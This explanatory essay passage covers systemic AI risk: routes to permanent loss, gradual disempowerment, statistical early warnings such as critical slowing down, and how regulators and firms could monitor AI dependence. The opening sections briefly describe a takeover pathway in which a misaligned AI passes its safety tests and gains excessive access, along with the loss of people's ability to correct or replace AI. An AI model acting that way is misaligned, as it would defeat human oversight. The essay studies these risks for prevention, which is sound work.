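A worldwide disaster need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes what must go wrong for an initial failure to lead to one of three permanent outcomes: human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or the loss of human influence. In one route, a badly aligned system passes its safety tests, operators give it too much access, regulators fail to restrict it, and nobody stops it in time. For the damage to be permanent, survivors must also be unable to rebuild.

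Some routes bypass part of this sequence. For example, a well-aligned system can do great damage on a malicious user's instructions. But an account of any such route must still explain why the remaining safeguards would fail. Evidence that an error can spread from one company to another is therefore far from enough to show that it could end civilisation.

Safeguards that share a weakness can fail together, much like AI checkers that make the same mistakes. A single communications failure could disable several at once. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend examining what safeguards depend on instead of just counting them.

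They also separate disasters from slow routes when adding up the risk:

chance of permanent loss = (chance of disaster × chance of no recovery) + chance of permanent loss without a disaster

With illustrative values of 5 per cent for the chance of a disaster, 10 per cent for the chance of not recovering from it and 1 per cent for the slow route, the total risk is 1.5 per cent. A government that prepared only for disasters would overlook the slow route, which accounts for two thirds of that risk.

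On the slow route, people can delegate a great deal to AI without losing control, as long as they can still challenge its decisions, replace it and change the rules. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a legal right to switch off a system may be of little use if hospitals or banks cannot operate without it. They also warn that a long period without recovery does not prove that recovery is impossible.

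### Votes, property and resistance

One objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people will still have political power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents, argues that people will keep the right to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Governments could tax AI agents and support people who lose their jobs. People may work less when their taxes rise, and the paper suggests that taxes on AI agents might distort behaviour less because AI may have no sense of leisure.

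Property protects people's influence only if they keep a large enough share of it. Suppose people own 90 per cent of all wealth and AI-run corporations with no human owners have the other 10 per cent. People spend part of their returns, so their wealth grows by 3 per cent a year, while the corporations reinvest everything and grow by 8 per cent. After 50 years people are more than four times as rich, but their share has fallen to about 46 per cent. A tax that cut the corporations' growth to 3 per cent would keep people's share at 90 per cent, but people would need enough political power to pass and enforce it.

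Duvenaud doubts that people would keep this power if they lived on a basic income from the state. He expects campaigning for larger payments would become the only way to get ahead, and many citizens would become full-time activists. He also suggests that others might come to see supporting "legacy humans" as a waste of resources that could run millions of virtual beings. The prediction about activism follows fairly directly from people's incentives, but the one about legacy humans requires a radical change in values.

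Jedlička criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He considers their scenarios rather unlikely to unfold as described, because people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and fight back. The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss voting and other balancing forces, and argue that AI would weaken them. But they do not show that these forces would weaken faster than people would mobilise.

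If losing income makes people more politically active instead of less, the link from the economy to politics in the two-loop example changes from 0.3 to −0.3. The joint disturbance then shrinks by about 15 per cent a trip on average until it dies out. Whether the link is positive or negative may depend on the country and on how quickly incomes fall.

Jedlička does not expect resistance to be peaceful. He thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause severe social conflict, which he calls a "social singularity". Resistance could therefore prevent gradual disempowerment and still do great damage.

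### Time to respond and help from AI

If disempowerment is slow, people may have time to understand it and respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, contrasts this with an AI takeover or a coup, where powerful opponents would resist any response and the danger might become clear too late. The essay also argues that because human leaders can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, handing some decisions to better, aligned AI systems might increase people's effective control.

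Sienicki and Sienicki agree that institutions can learn, as they did with aviation and nuclear energy, but reply that improving institutions may still fall behind if AI advances faster than they adapt. More time also helps only if people recognise the problem while they can still act on it, and in the two-loop example the economic loss looked reassuring at first.

Corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, would make mistakes easier to reverse. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another online essay, claims that corrigibility would solve the problem, but it would not settle who gets to make the corrections. A company could use its power over a corrigible system to serve its own interests.

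Good advice from AI might not be enough either. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model, firms already foresee the fall in demand, so better forecasts would not stop them from replacing too many workers. AI might help more by making it easier to negotiate agreements and detect firms that break them, which would deal with the externality.

The argument may also be too general to test. A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought *Gradual Disempowerment* needed more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. Researchers could test some of its premises separately, for example by comparing governments that have automated much of their work with similar ones that have not, to see whether the first group has become less responsive to voters. If it has not, the third premise would look weaker, at least for the amount of automation tried so far.

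### How experts rate the risk

Experts use different scales for severity. As a rough guide, Arnscheidt and colleagues count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or about 800 million people. Grey and Segerie use a similar figure for the number of people affected, and reserve the term "existential" for harm that permanently prevents humanity from reaching its potential. Gradual disempowerment could be existential by this definition without killing anyone, so a scale based on deaths would miss it.

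The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists effects on jobs and human autonomy as systemic risks. It lists loss of control over AI separately, as a malfunction, and notes that experts disagree about how likely it is. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, however, people lose control partly because they lose their jobs and autonomy.

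Researchers differ widely on how likely a catastrophe is. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who puts the chance of catastrophe through a similar process at 50 per cent. His figure is a personal judgement, unsupported by measured loop gains. Jedlička doubts that the gradual scenarios would unfold as described, and Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a number because they consider the steps leading to a permanent outcome too uncertain.

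Experts also disagree about recovery. Grey and Segerie cite researchers who consider a permanent collapse of civilisation possible but extremely unlikely, while Arnscheidt and colleagues say it is unclear whether the world could recover from a global collapse. Resolving this disagreement would not settle the risk of gradual disempowerment, because people can lose their influence while civilisation keeps working. To compare their estimates properly, forecasters would have to agree on a specific outcome and date, such as whether, in 2050, voters in most democracies could still replace their government and change its AI policy.

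## Statistical signs that a system is losing stability

People can stop a harmful feedback loop only if they notice it in time, but the harm may still look small when a tipping point is close. Recovery times could give an earlier warning, because systems near some kinds of tipping point recover more slowly from small disturbances. This effect is called critical slowing down.

### Slower recovery and wider swings

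Let *x* be a system's distance from its normal level. In each period a fraction *a* of that distance remains, and a new random disturbance arrives:

*x*(next) = *a* × *x* + noise

The fraction of a disturbance that remains after one period, *a*, determines how quickly a system recovers. If *a* is 0.5, 3 per cent of the disturbance remains after five periods. If *a* is 0.9, 59 per cent remains, and if *a* is 1, the system never recovers. When one period is the time it takes to go once around a feedback loop, *a* is the loop gain.

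Slow recovery also makes the system swing more widely, because old disturbances are still present when new ones arrive. Each period keeps *a*² of the variance and adds the variance of the noise. The two effects balance when:

variance = noise variance / (1 − *a*²)

Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore raises the variance from 1.33 to 5.26 times that of the noise. Successive values also become more alike, because the correlation between each value and the next (the lag-1 autocorrelation) equals *a*. Researchers can look for both signs in ordinary fluctuations, without disturbing the system.

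Loops that overshoot have a negative *a*. When *a* is −0.9, the variance is again 5.26 times that of the noise, but the autocorrelation is −0.9. Someone who waited for the autocorrelation to rise would miss a loop in which patrols and burglaries alternate.

In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and nine co-authors argued in *Nature* that ecosystems, the climate and financial markets could all show the same three signs before a tipping point: slower recovery, higher autocorrelation and higher variance. One co-author, Dakos, included the review in his 2011 thesis, *Expecting the Unexpected*, and tested the signs in simulations. Autocorrelation was more reliable than variance. In three models of land turning to desert, slower recovery after a deliberate push was the only sign that worked every time.

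### Calculating the signal from data

Suppose an engineer has the average response time of a chatbot service for every hour. She first subtracts the trend and the daily cycle, then calculates the variance and the autocorrelation within a window of, say, 200 hours. Moving the window forward an hour at a time gives a series for each measure, and a lasting rise in both would be a warning.

Each of these choices can distort the result. Leaving the trend in a steadily climbing series creates a false signal, because the climb itself makes neighbouring values alike. Subtracting a very flexible trend line can hide a real signal, because the line follows the slow swings so closely that they are removed with it.

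Short windows give unreliable estimates. If *a* rose from 0.5 to 0.7, a researcher would need at least 125 values from before the change and 125 from after it to distinguish the rise from chance. Collecting these would take about eight months with daily data, but almost 21 years with monthly data. Longer windows give steadier estimates but mix old data with new, which delays the warning. Neighbouring windows also share most of their values, so a chance rise can last for many windows and look like a trend.

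Infrequent measurements can hide slow recovery. A system with an autocorrelation of 0.9 from day to day has one of only 0.48 from week to week. Changes in the disturbances also affect these statistics. Larger disturbances raise the variance and longer-lasting ones raise the autocorrelation, even if the system recovers as quickly as before.

### Tests on drones, a lake and beehives

A feedback loop between sensors and motors keeps a drone level. For *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues flew an autonomous drone 247 times with 0, 10 or 15 per cent damage to the blades of one propeller. The drone consistently lost control at about 30 per cent damage, and occasionally at 15 per cent in demanding conditions. The researchers calculated the autocorrelation of each rotor's speed over windows of 0.6 seconds.

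Autocorrelation rose with damage, even at 10 per cent, when the drone still seemed to fly normally. The difference at that level was small. A reading from the damaged drone was higher than one from an undamaged drone 59 per cent of the time, when 50 per cent would mean no difference. At 15 per cent damage, it was higher 76 per cent of the time. The result held for most of the window lengths the researchers tried, although longer windows weakened it. A person also flew a second drone 120 times using more tolerant software. That drone could hover with 55 per cent damage and showed a similar rise.

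The experiments don't show how long before a failure the signal would appear, because each drone flight lasted about a minute with a fixed level of damage, and the analysis covered only flights that ended without a crash. Van Beers and colleagues add that the signal can't show how close a system is to the threshold, and that it has to be compared with readings from a healthy system.

A lake experiment gives a rough estimate of warning time. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing, though it was already reorganising by then. The conditions were unusually favourable, because the researchers caused the change slowly and knew what to look for.

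The signal did badly in a test on honey bees. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) examined temperatures from ten hives in northern Italy. Parasitic mites infested five of the colonies, and four of those collapsed. Beekeepers treated the other five, and all of them survived. The researchers scored each indicator by how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

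| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy ones. A fall in average temperature distinguished the two groups slightly better. But with only ten hives, chance alone would typically put a useless indicator's score about 0.19 above or below 0.5, so none of these scores is clearly different from 0.5.

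The simulations in the same study give a stronger reason for doubt. They included a real tipping point with critical slowing down, but detecting the signal took about 1,600 days of data, and a year of data was not enough however often the researchers sampled it. Proverbio and colleagues suggest further reasons for the failure in real hives: temperature is a poor measure of a colony's strength, the death rate may change too fast, and the random disturbances were strongly correlated over time.

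### Sudden changes without slowing

A ball in a valley shows why some changes give no warning. As the valley gets flatter, the ball rolls back more slowly after a push, which is called critical slowing down. But a hard enough kick, or several random nudges in the same direction, can knock the ball out of a steep valley without the valley ever flattening. The valley may also flatten too fast for anyone to measure the change.

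Some systems work normally until they reach a fixed limit. In *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026) studied AI agents that keep notes on past tasks. They tested whether 14 statistics, such as how similar the notes were, changed before the agents' accuracy fell. None gave a reliable warning in the main test. In new runs of up to 5,000 tasks, agents failed completely only when they put all their notes into every prompt. In one such run, the success rate dropped to zero as the notes passed the model's input limit of 272,000 tokens (short pieces of text), which counting tokens would have predicted.

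Gupta and colleagues also trained warning rules on older data and applied them to the new runs. The rules raised an alarm in 57 per cent of checks on stable agents but in only 18 per cent of checks on agents that had already failed. This shows that a warning rule can work much worse on a system it wasn't designed for. It was not a test of critical slowing down, because the statistics described the notes and did not measure recovery.

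### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when trouble is rare. Suppose trouble follows 1 per cent of weeks, and a test catches 90 per cent of those cases but also sounds in 5 per cent of the other weeks. Over 10,000 weeks:

- trouble follows 100 weeks, and the test sounds in 90 of them;
- no trouble follows 9,900 weeks, and the test sounds in 495 of them.

The test raises 585 alarms, of which 90, or about 15 per cent, are correct. If trouble followed only 0.1 per cent of weeks, fewer than 2 per cent of alarms would be correct.

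Requiring two tests to agree can make alarms much more reliable. If the tests' errors are independent, both tests give an alarm in 81 of the 100 weeks before trouble and in about 25 of the other weeks, so about 77 per cent of joint alarms are right. But variance and autocorrelation calculated from the same data are often wrong at the same time. If the second test repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only about 25 per cent of joint alarms would be right.

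If an alarm is right 15 per cent of the time, acting on it every time is worthwhile when each correct alarm prevents harm worth more than 6.5 times the cost of a response. Such an alarm might justify an extra check of a data centre's spare capacity, but probably not closing a stock market three times a year.

To learn the false-alarm rate, researchers need to know how often the same signs appeared in systems that survived, so studying past collapses alone isn't enough. The bee study included systems that survived.

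### Which AI loops meet the conditions

The method needs frequent data, a stable baseline and a gradual approach to a threshold. The table gives a rough judgement for each of the eight loops.

| Loop | Frequency of data | Stable baseline | Gradual approach to a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Daily or faster | Broken by each retraining | Possible as more people act on forecasts |
| Training | Once per model | No, because the design changes too | Not if each model learns only from the last one |
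| Similarity | Daily, from company logs | Weak, because users and tasks change | Unknown |
| Shared decisions | With each application | Weak, because jobs and applicants change | Uncertain, as one large firm can switch at once |
| Skill | Rare tests without AI | Weak, because cases differ | Likely, over years |
| Demand | Monthly or quarterly | Weak, because of recessions and booms | Possible, over years |
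| Finance | Every second | Weak, because news changes how much prices move | Possible for growing debt, not for a fake headline |
| Infrastructure | Every second | Fairly good without daily cycles | Likely for overload, not for a faulty update |

Statistical warning signs are most likely to be useful for overload in computer services. In a standard model of a queue with random arrivals, a request takes on average five times its processing time when the service is 80 per cent busy, and 20 times when it is 95 per cent busy. Backlogs also take longer to clear as the load rises. But engineers know the capacity of their servers, so measuring the load directly may give a better warning than any general statistic.

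Financial data are plentiful but hard to interpret. A share price has an *a* close to 1 even in calm markets, because investors have already acted on most of what they know and the next move is nearly random. A value close to 1 therefore can't signal danger. If traders found a reliable sign of a coming crash, they would sell early, which could remove the sign or bring the crash forward.

Models trained only on the latest model's output have a similar problem. In the earlier example of estimating average height, each new estimate equalled the last one plus noise, so *a* was 1 from the first round and had no room to rise. *Entropy Collapse* (2025), a theoretical paper, claims that a loss of variety in AI systems would never produce critical slowing down, because the change is abrupt. This reason is doubtful, since Scheffer and his co-authors describe abrupt changes that follow critical slowing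 down. The claim may still hold for the models the paper studies.

No published study appears to have validated critical slowing down as a warning sign in a real social or economic system affected by AI. The nearest example is *Human Values Matter* (2026), which simulated societies of language-model agents and found higher autocorrelation when the agents lacked benevolence. This suggests that societies of agents without benevolence were less stable, but it doesn't test whether autocorrelation could predict a collapse in a human society.

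Warnings designed for a single technical system have done better. *RAGEN* (2025) found that during training, the spread of an AI agent's rewards and the variety of its output often became unstable before its performance fell. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) used four failed training runs to fix a warning rule, then tested it on other runs. The rule gave warning 73, 53 and 13 steps before three further failures, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. Three failures are too few to establish how reliable the rule is. Developers can also repeat a failed training run, whereas researchers have few economic collapses to learn from.

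### Rising correlation between parts

A network can become less stable even when each part looks normal. Suppose 100 funds have independent returns with equal variance. If the correlation between every pair rises to 0.1, the variance of their average return becomes about 11 times as large, even though no single fund has become more volatile.

Correlation between the parts of a network can also warn of instability, but it is harder to measure precisely than the variance of each part. With 101 observations of two parts that each have a variance of 1 and a covariance (the unscaled form of correlation) of 0.3, the typical error is about 14 per cent for each variance and 35 per cent for the covariance. *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals* (Yu, MacLaren and Masuda, 2025) found that, in simulated networks, averaging the variances of single parts gave better warnings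 than including the covariances.

Regulators may not need to observe every part of a system to detect that it is losing stability. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, simulated networks whose parts can fall into step, as the walkers on the Millennium Bridge did. In networks of 43 to 217 parts, observing three to five well-chosen ones gave warnings nearly as good as observing them all. But to choose those parts, Kato and Masuda first had to observe the whole network when it was close to falling into step, which a regulator might not be able to do.

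Correlation can also rise because of a shared cause, such as many funds adopting similar models. Comparing the models directly could reveal this, but only an experiment could show whether a feedback loop was also contributing.

### Measuring the loop gain directly

Researchers can estimate the gain by making a small change to a system and measuring how much of the change remains after each pass through the feedback loop. For example, a video platform could raise the share of celebrity clips shown to a random group of users by 10 percentage points, then let its recommender retrain normally. If the group's share is still 6 points above a control group's after one retraining and 3.6 points above after two, the gain is 0.6.

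Researchers can also measure the links of a loop separately and multiply them. Suppose that in one experiment, ten extra hours of AI use a month lower people's test scores by 4 points, and in another, each point lost leads to an extra half hour of AI use. Ten hours then lead to another two, a gain of 0.2. If the standard errors are 1 point and 0.2 hours, the standard error of the gain is about 0.09. This estimate is imprecise, but it is still far below 1, the gain at which the loop would start to run away.

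Tests on individuals miss effects that pass between people. If a bank gives AI agents to 1 per cent of its customers, their withdrawals are too small to alarm anyone else. Randomising whole towns or separate markets would capture more of the loop, but the test would need many of them. Researchers should not start a bank run to measure its gain, so they would have to rely on simulations or past runs. If they have a credible model of how a system works, they can also fit it to past data. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) describes this approach as sensible for systems such as coral reefs.

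Giving a system a small push lets an observer measure the gain only at the current level of use. The gain can rise with use, as it may have on the Millennium Bridge with each extra walker. A bank that measured a gain of 0.3 when 10 per cent of its customers used agents would need to measure again at 20 and 30 per cent.

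## What can be measured now, and who would act on it

Measuring a loop gain usually takes an experiment. Simpler indicators can show whether the conditions for a loop are getting stronger, for example whether more firms depend on one supplier. The table gives at least one indicator for each of the eight loops, with a separate row for shared knowledge. The warning times are rough estimates of the time between a clear change in the indicator and serious harm.

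| Loop | Direct indicator | Who holds the data | Likely warning time | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Difference between ordinary outcomes and those in a random sample the model did not affect | Lenders, police forces, platforms | Months | Retrain on the random sample |
| Training | Accuracy on rare subjects in each new model | AI developers | One model generation | Add human text on those subjects |
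| Similarity | Variety of answers to fixed questions | Anyone with access to the models | Months to years | Change post-training |
| Shared decisions | Shared errors, and people whom every firm rejects | Vendors and employers together | Weeks to months | Reassess rejected people independently |
| Skill | Accuracy of work done without AI | Employers | Months to years | Schedule regular work without AI |
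| Shared knowledge | Human contributions to public archives | Sites such as Wikipedia | Years | Publish solutions found in private |
| Demand | Income that displaced workers recover | Tax and statistics offices | Several months | Support incomes |
| Finance | Speed and total value of agents' transactions | Exchanges, brokers, banks | Minutes in a run, months as use grows | Limit speed and position size |
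| Infrastructure | Suppliers' shares, and time to restore manual work | Suppliers and their customers | Months for concentration, minutes for overload | Add spare capacity and hold drills |

Private companies hold most of these data, and each sees only part of a loop.

### Asking many models the same questions

A monitoring group could put the same 200 questions to ten models every month, 20 times each, which would produce 40,000 answers a month. Half the questions would have many good answers and half would have one right answer. The group would keep some of the questions secret, because developers might train models on published ones.

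For the open questions, the group would sort the answers by their main idea and calculate:

effective number of ideas = 1 / (sum of the squared share of each idea)

If 50 per cent of the answers compare time to a river, 30 per cent to a thief and 20 per cent to a weaver, the effective number is about 2.6. If the shares are 80, 10 and 10 per cent, it drops to about 1.5. For the questions with one right answer, the group would count how often different models make the same mistake, adjusting for the difficulty of each question.

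The results also need to reflect how many people use each model. If one of three models has 80 per cent of users and the others have 10 per cent each, two randomly chosen users have a 66 per cent chance of using the same model. Counting the three models equally would put that chance at 33 per cent.

The choice of questions is the main source of bias in measuring how alike models are. Short questions with an obvious answer make models look more alike than they are in ordinary use. Taking questions from real conversations reduces the problem, but public collections such as WildChat overrepresent heavy users.

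### Testing people without AI

An employer about to introduce AI could choose at random which teams get it first. Every three months, all the teams would do some randomly chosen work without AI, and experts who didn't know which team had done it would mark the results. The difference in marks between the teams that had AI and those still waiting for it would show how using AI had affected unaided skill. Where mistakes could hurt someone, the employer could test the teams on old cases with known outcomes instead.

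For such a test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80 to 75 per cent, the employer would need to mark about 1,100 cases from each group, for example 22 from each of 50 people. It would need more if some people were much more accurate than others.

The largest bias arises when employees choose whether to use AI. Those who avoid it may have been more skilled to begin with, which would make AI look more harmful than it is. Randomly assigning when each employee starts using AI solves this problem, but people may still try harder in a test than on an ordinary day.

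A withdrawal drill tests the whole organisation. The employer switches off the AI for a day and measures how long staff take to bring manual work up to a set level. An insurer that receives 1,000 claims a day and can settle 600 by hand would delay 400 claims in each drill. Four drills a year would delay about 0.6 per cent of its claims, assuming 250 working days. If staff settled 600 claims in the first drill, 500 in the second and 400 in the third, the insurer would learn before a real outage that its capacity to settle claims by hand was falling.

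A drill in which one insurer works without its AI can still give too hopeful a result. The insurer might bring in temporary staff, who would be hard to find if every insurer lost its AI on the same day.

### Mapping suppliers below the first contract

A supplier map starts with a service that people need, such as payments, and lists the companies that provide it. The mapmaker asks each company which models, cloud services, data centres and networks it uses, then asks those suppliers the same question, and so on down the chain. Removing one supplier at a time from the map shows which services would stop without it.

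Suppose six banks buy fraud-detection software from three firms, and each firm supplies two of the banks. Two of the firms use the same AI model, and all three firms run their models in the same data centre.

| Level | Largest supplier | Banks that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| First contract | A software firm | 2 of 6 |
| Second level | A model developer | 4 of 6 |
| Third level | A data centre | 6 of 6 |

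A regulator who looked only at the banks' own contracts would think that no failure could affect more than a third of them.

Missing information tends to make the map understate concentration, because companies that share an unknown supplier look independent. Suppliers may keep their contracts confidential or not know who is further down the chain. After the outages of 3 September 2026, for example, outsiders could not establish whether Claude and Grok had failed in the same data centre. The map can also exaggerate the danger if it leaves out backup suppliers, so the mapmaker should record which backups customers have tested at full load.

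### What financial authorities collect

Financial authorities have done more of this work than most other public bodies, but they collect data infrequently. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports a survey of its members, mainly central banks, regulators and finance ministries. The survey received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption, but fewer than half did so every year and none more often. Yearly surveys are frequent enough to track the spread of AI agents, but not to detect a bank run that takes 20 minutes.

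The authorities also know more about how widely firms use AI than about the risks this creates. Many ask firms whether they use AI from outside suppliers, but only a few ask how critical that AI is, and only a few collect data on whether AI makes traders act alike. Firms answer inconsistently. A bank that modifies a supplier's model may report it as "third-party" or as "internally developed", so the figures leave out some dependence on suppliers.

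Public data are more frequent but less specific. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks, but the survey's coverage of the largest financial firms is uneven. The Financial Stability Board suggests combining indirect measures, such as job advertisements and patents, with direct measures of how critical each supplier is and how easily firms could replace it. National authorities can adopt or ignore these suggestions.

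The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey UK financial firms' use of AI every two years. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Breeden (2026) describes this survey and discussions with banks, insurers and traders. Breeden writes that firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that would create systemic risk, but that the risk could grow quickly.

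The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, sets out the Bank's plans to track whether AI companies can build enough infrastructure, how they pay for it, what AI can do, and how quickly businesses and households adopt it. Trading firms reported using more autonomous AI mainly for research, programming and surveillance, similar to what Breeden's letter describes.

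Other parts of the Bank's work are still experiments or open questions. Project Logos, with the Bank for International Settlements, will simulate a market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. Bank staff are also studying agents that trade or make payments. The report leaves open whether regulators have the indicators and powers to contain the collective behaviour of such agents.

Published European work includes more warnings and proposals than measurements. *AI may be going too far, too fast* (Central Banking, 2026) reports that Cornelia Holthausen of the European Central Bank (ECB) warned that rapid advances in AI pose several risks to financial stability. Experiments with AI investors, described in an ECB article, tested how a run might start but did not monitor real funds. In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for risks across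 the EU's financial system, proposed adapting capital rules and circuit breakers to AI.

The EU does collect data on suppliers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts that also covers important subcontractors. In November 2025, European regulators used these registers to designate 19 technology companies as critical, which brought them under direct oversight.

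The UK has a similar power but was slower to use it. Regulators published rules for "critical third parties" in November 2024, but the Treasury had not designated any by April 2026. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the powers were "sitting unused". It also reports that a Treasury minister expected the first decisions that year. In July the Bank of England was still stressing that the regime needed to be put into operation.

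### What the law requires companies to report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Article 73 will place a similar reporting duty on providers of high-risk systems once the Act's rules for those systems apply.

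A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with Article 55. It gives them between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. As Hacker and colleagues describe, it names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code also lists speed, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal as features that can contribute to systemic risk. Many feedback loops have these features, but developers have to identify any risks beyond the four themselves.

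Incident reports from single companies can miss a failure that several systems cause together. Suppose each of ten AI companies has agents that sell $300 million of shares in the same minute. Each company sees an ordinary amount of trading by agents that followed their instructions, so it has no malfunction to report, even though the exchange sees $3 billion of sales. Similarly, ten employers can reject the same person without any of their models malfunctioning. Slow harms, such as a gradual loss of skill, are even harder to report because they don't happen on a particular date.

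The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights, elections and public health, including risks from their recommender systems. Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a model built into such a platform meets the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless significant new risks emerge. Hacker and colleagues want companies to assess the model and the platform together, because a recommender system can spread a model's mistake to millions of people. A joint assessment would help with one company's products, but it would not show how agents from different companies interact.

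The AI Office could find some joint failures by comparing reports from different companies. Each report would need to give the exact time of the failure and name the suppliers involved. The Office would also need reports of events that caused little harm, since three minor faults at the same data centre might be the only warning before a major one.

### Incident databases, usage reports and audits

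Outside the official system, researchers can use three other sources.

| Source | What it covers | Who has access | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Harms that people noticed and reported | Usually anyone | Slow changes and private failures |
| Developers' usage reports | Large numbers of conversations with one company's products | The company, which chooses what to publish | Rivals' products and what users do afterwards |
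| Independent audits | The systems and records an auditor can examine | The auditor, under a contract or legal power | Connections to companies outside the audit |

Incident databases are the easiest to use, but they don't measure the rate of harm. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, for example, relies on news coverage, so its count depends on what journalists choose to report. Even with perfect reporting, if incidents doubled while use tripled, incidents per use would fall by a third. Developers have the figures on use, so combining those with incident counts would be more informative than either alone.

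Audits can reveal harms that never make the news. For example, no incident database would have contained the joint rejections in the pymetrics study. But the researchers depended on a company willing to share its records, and companies with worse results may be less willing. A legal right of access would reduce this bias, although auditors would have to protect applicants' personal data.

### From an indicator to a decision

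A measurement is more likely to lead to action if someone has decided beforehand what level would require it. Myakala and colleagues do this with their detector of synthetic text. They choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 5 per cent, then score many samples of text from before AI writing was common and set the threshold at the score that only 5 per cent of those samples exceed. When a collection of text scores above the threshold, the developer removes the worst parts until the score is acceptable.

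Regulators could respond to supplier concentration in similar steps. If 40 per cent of banks' payment services depended on one data centre, the regulator might ask the banks for plans to move elsewhere. At 60 per cent, it might require them to test those plans together. These levels are illustrative, and companies may split contracts to stay just below any fixed threshold.

Stress tests show whether a system could cope if an indicator reached a dangerous level. The Bank of England examined a scenario in which disappointment with AI caused US share prices to fall by 45 per cent over six quarters, and companies' borrowing costs rose sharply. UK output fell by 2.2 percentage points. This was milder than earlier tests that UK banks had passed. But government bond markets kept working in the scenario, and the Bank says the consequences could have been more serious if they had not.

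A conventional stress test can miss feedback because it tests each bank separately. The Bank of England's "system-wide exploratory scenario" combines the reactions of many firms. In the first exercise, investors withdrew money from funds, the funds sold assets, and worried banks became more selective about lending against government bonds. In a similar exercise for AI, companies could report what they would do if two model providers failed, which would show whether they all planned to switch to the same third provider.

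Some responses have to be ready before a crisis. UK banks hold a buffer of extra capital, currently 2 per cent of their risk-weighted UK exposures, which the Bank of England can release in a crisis so that they keep lending. Spare computing capacity and trained staff could be held in reserve for an AI outage in the same way. The Bank of England is considering whether critical services should have a "stand-in facility" to provide a minimum level of service. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, called in August for better recovery from failures that hit several institutions at once.

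Limits on concentration can make small failures more common. Suppose everyone uses a supplier that is down on 0.2 per cent of days, and the only alternative is down on 1 per cent. A rule that no supplier may serve more than half the market would halve the share of the market that one supplier's failure could affect, but average downtime would triple to 0.6 per cent.

Powers to slow automated activity also need to be set up before they are needed. Regulators could now require banks to identify which transfers are made by AI agents, and impose a speed limit only if agents came to make a large share of all transfers.

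Outside finance, it is often unclear who would act. An employer can arrange for its staff to work without AI, and a medical regulator could require doctors to do so. But no public body appears to have a clear duty to measure the variety of people's ideas or to respond if public archives decline.

### The case for waiting

Acting on a weak signal can cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a yearly drill costs a company £1 million and would halve the £50 million cost of a major outage. The drill saves £25 million if the outage happens, so it is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of an outage is above 4 per cent. If an indicator raised the estimated chance from 1 to 2 per cent, the drill would still not be worthwhile unless it also protected other companies.

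A quick response can also cause the kind of failure it was meant to prevent. With AI now finding software flaws quickly, Mozilla reported fixing 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times the usual number. The Bank of England expects financial firms to install fixes faster and more often, and warns that rushed or poorly tested fixes can cause outages, as CrowdStrike's update did in 2024.

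Public warnings could help cause the harm they are meant to prevent. If a regulator announced that AI agents could empty a particular bank within minutes, some customers might withdraw their money immediately. The regulator could keep the warning indicator secret, but then outsiders could not check whether it had acted in time.

The authorities that the Financial Stability Board interviewed also preferred to rely on rules that apply to any technology, unless AI-specific ones became necessary. General rules don't become outdated with each new model, and a bank needs a backup for a critical supplier whether or not that supplier uses AI. But these rules work less well for risks that come from many AI systems behaving alike, because every bank could follow them perfectly and the risk would remain.

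These arguments apply much less to collecting data, which costs less than restricting a technology and can sometimes only be done early. An employer that waits until all its staff use AI will have no comparison group when it tests how well they work without it.
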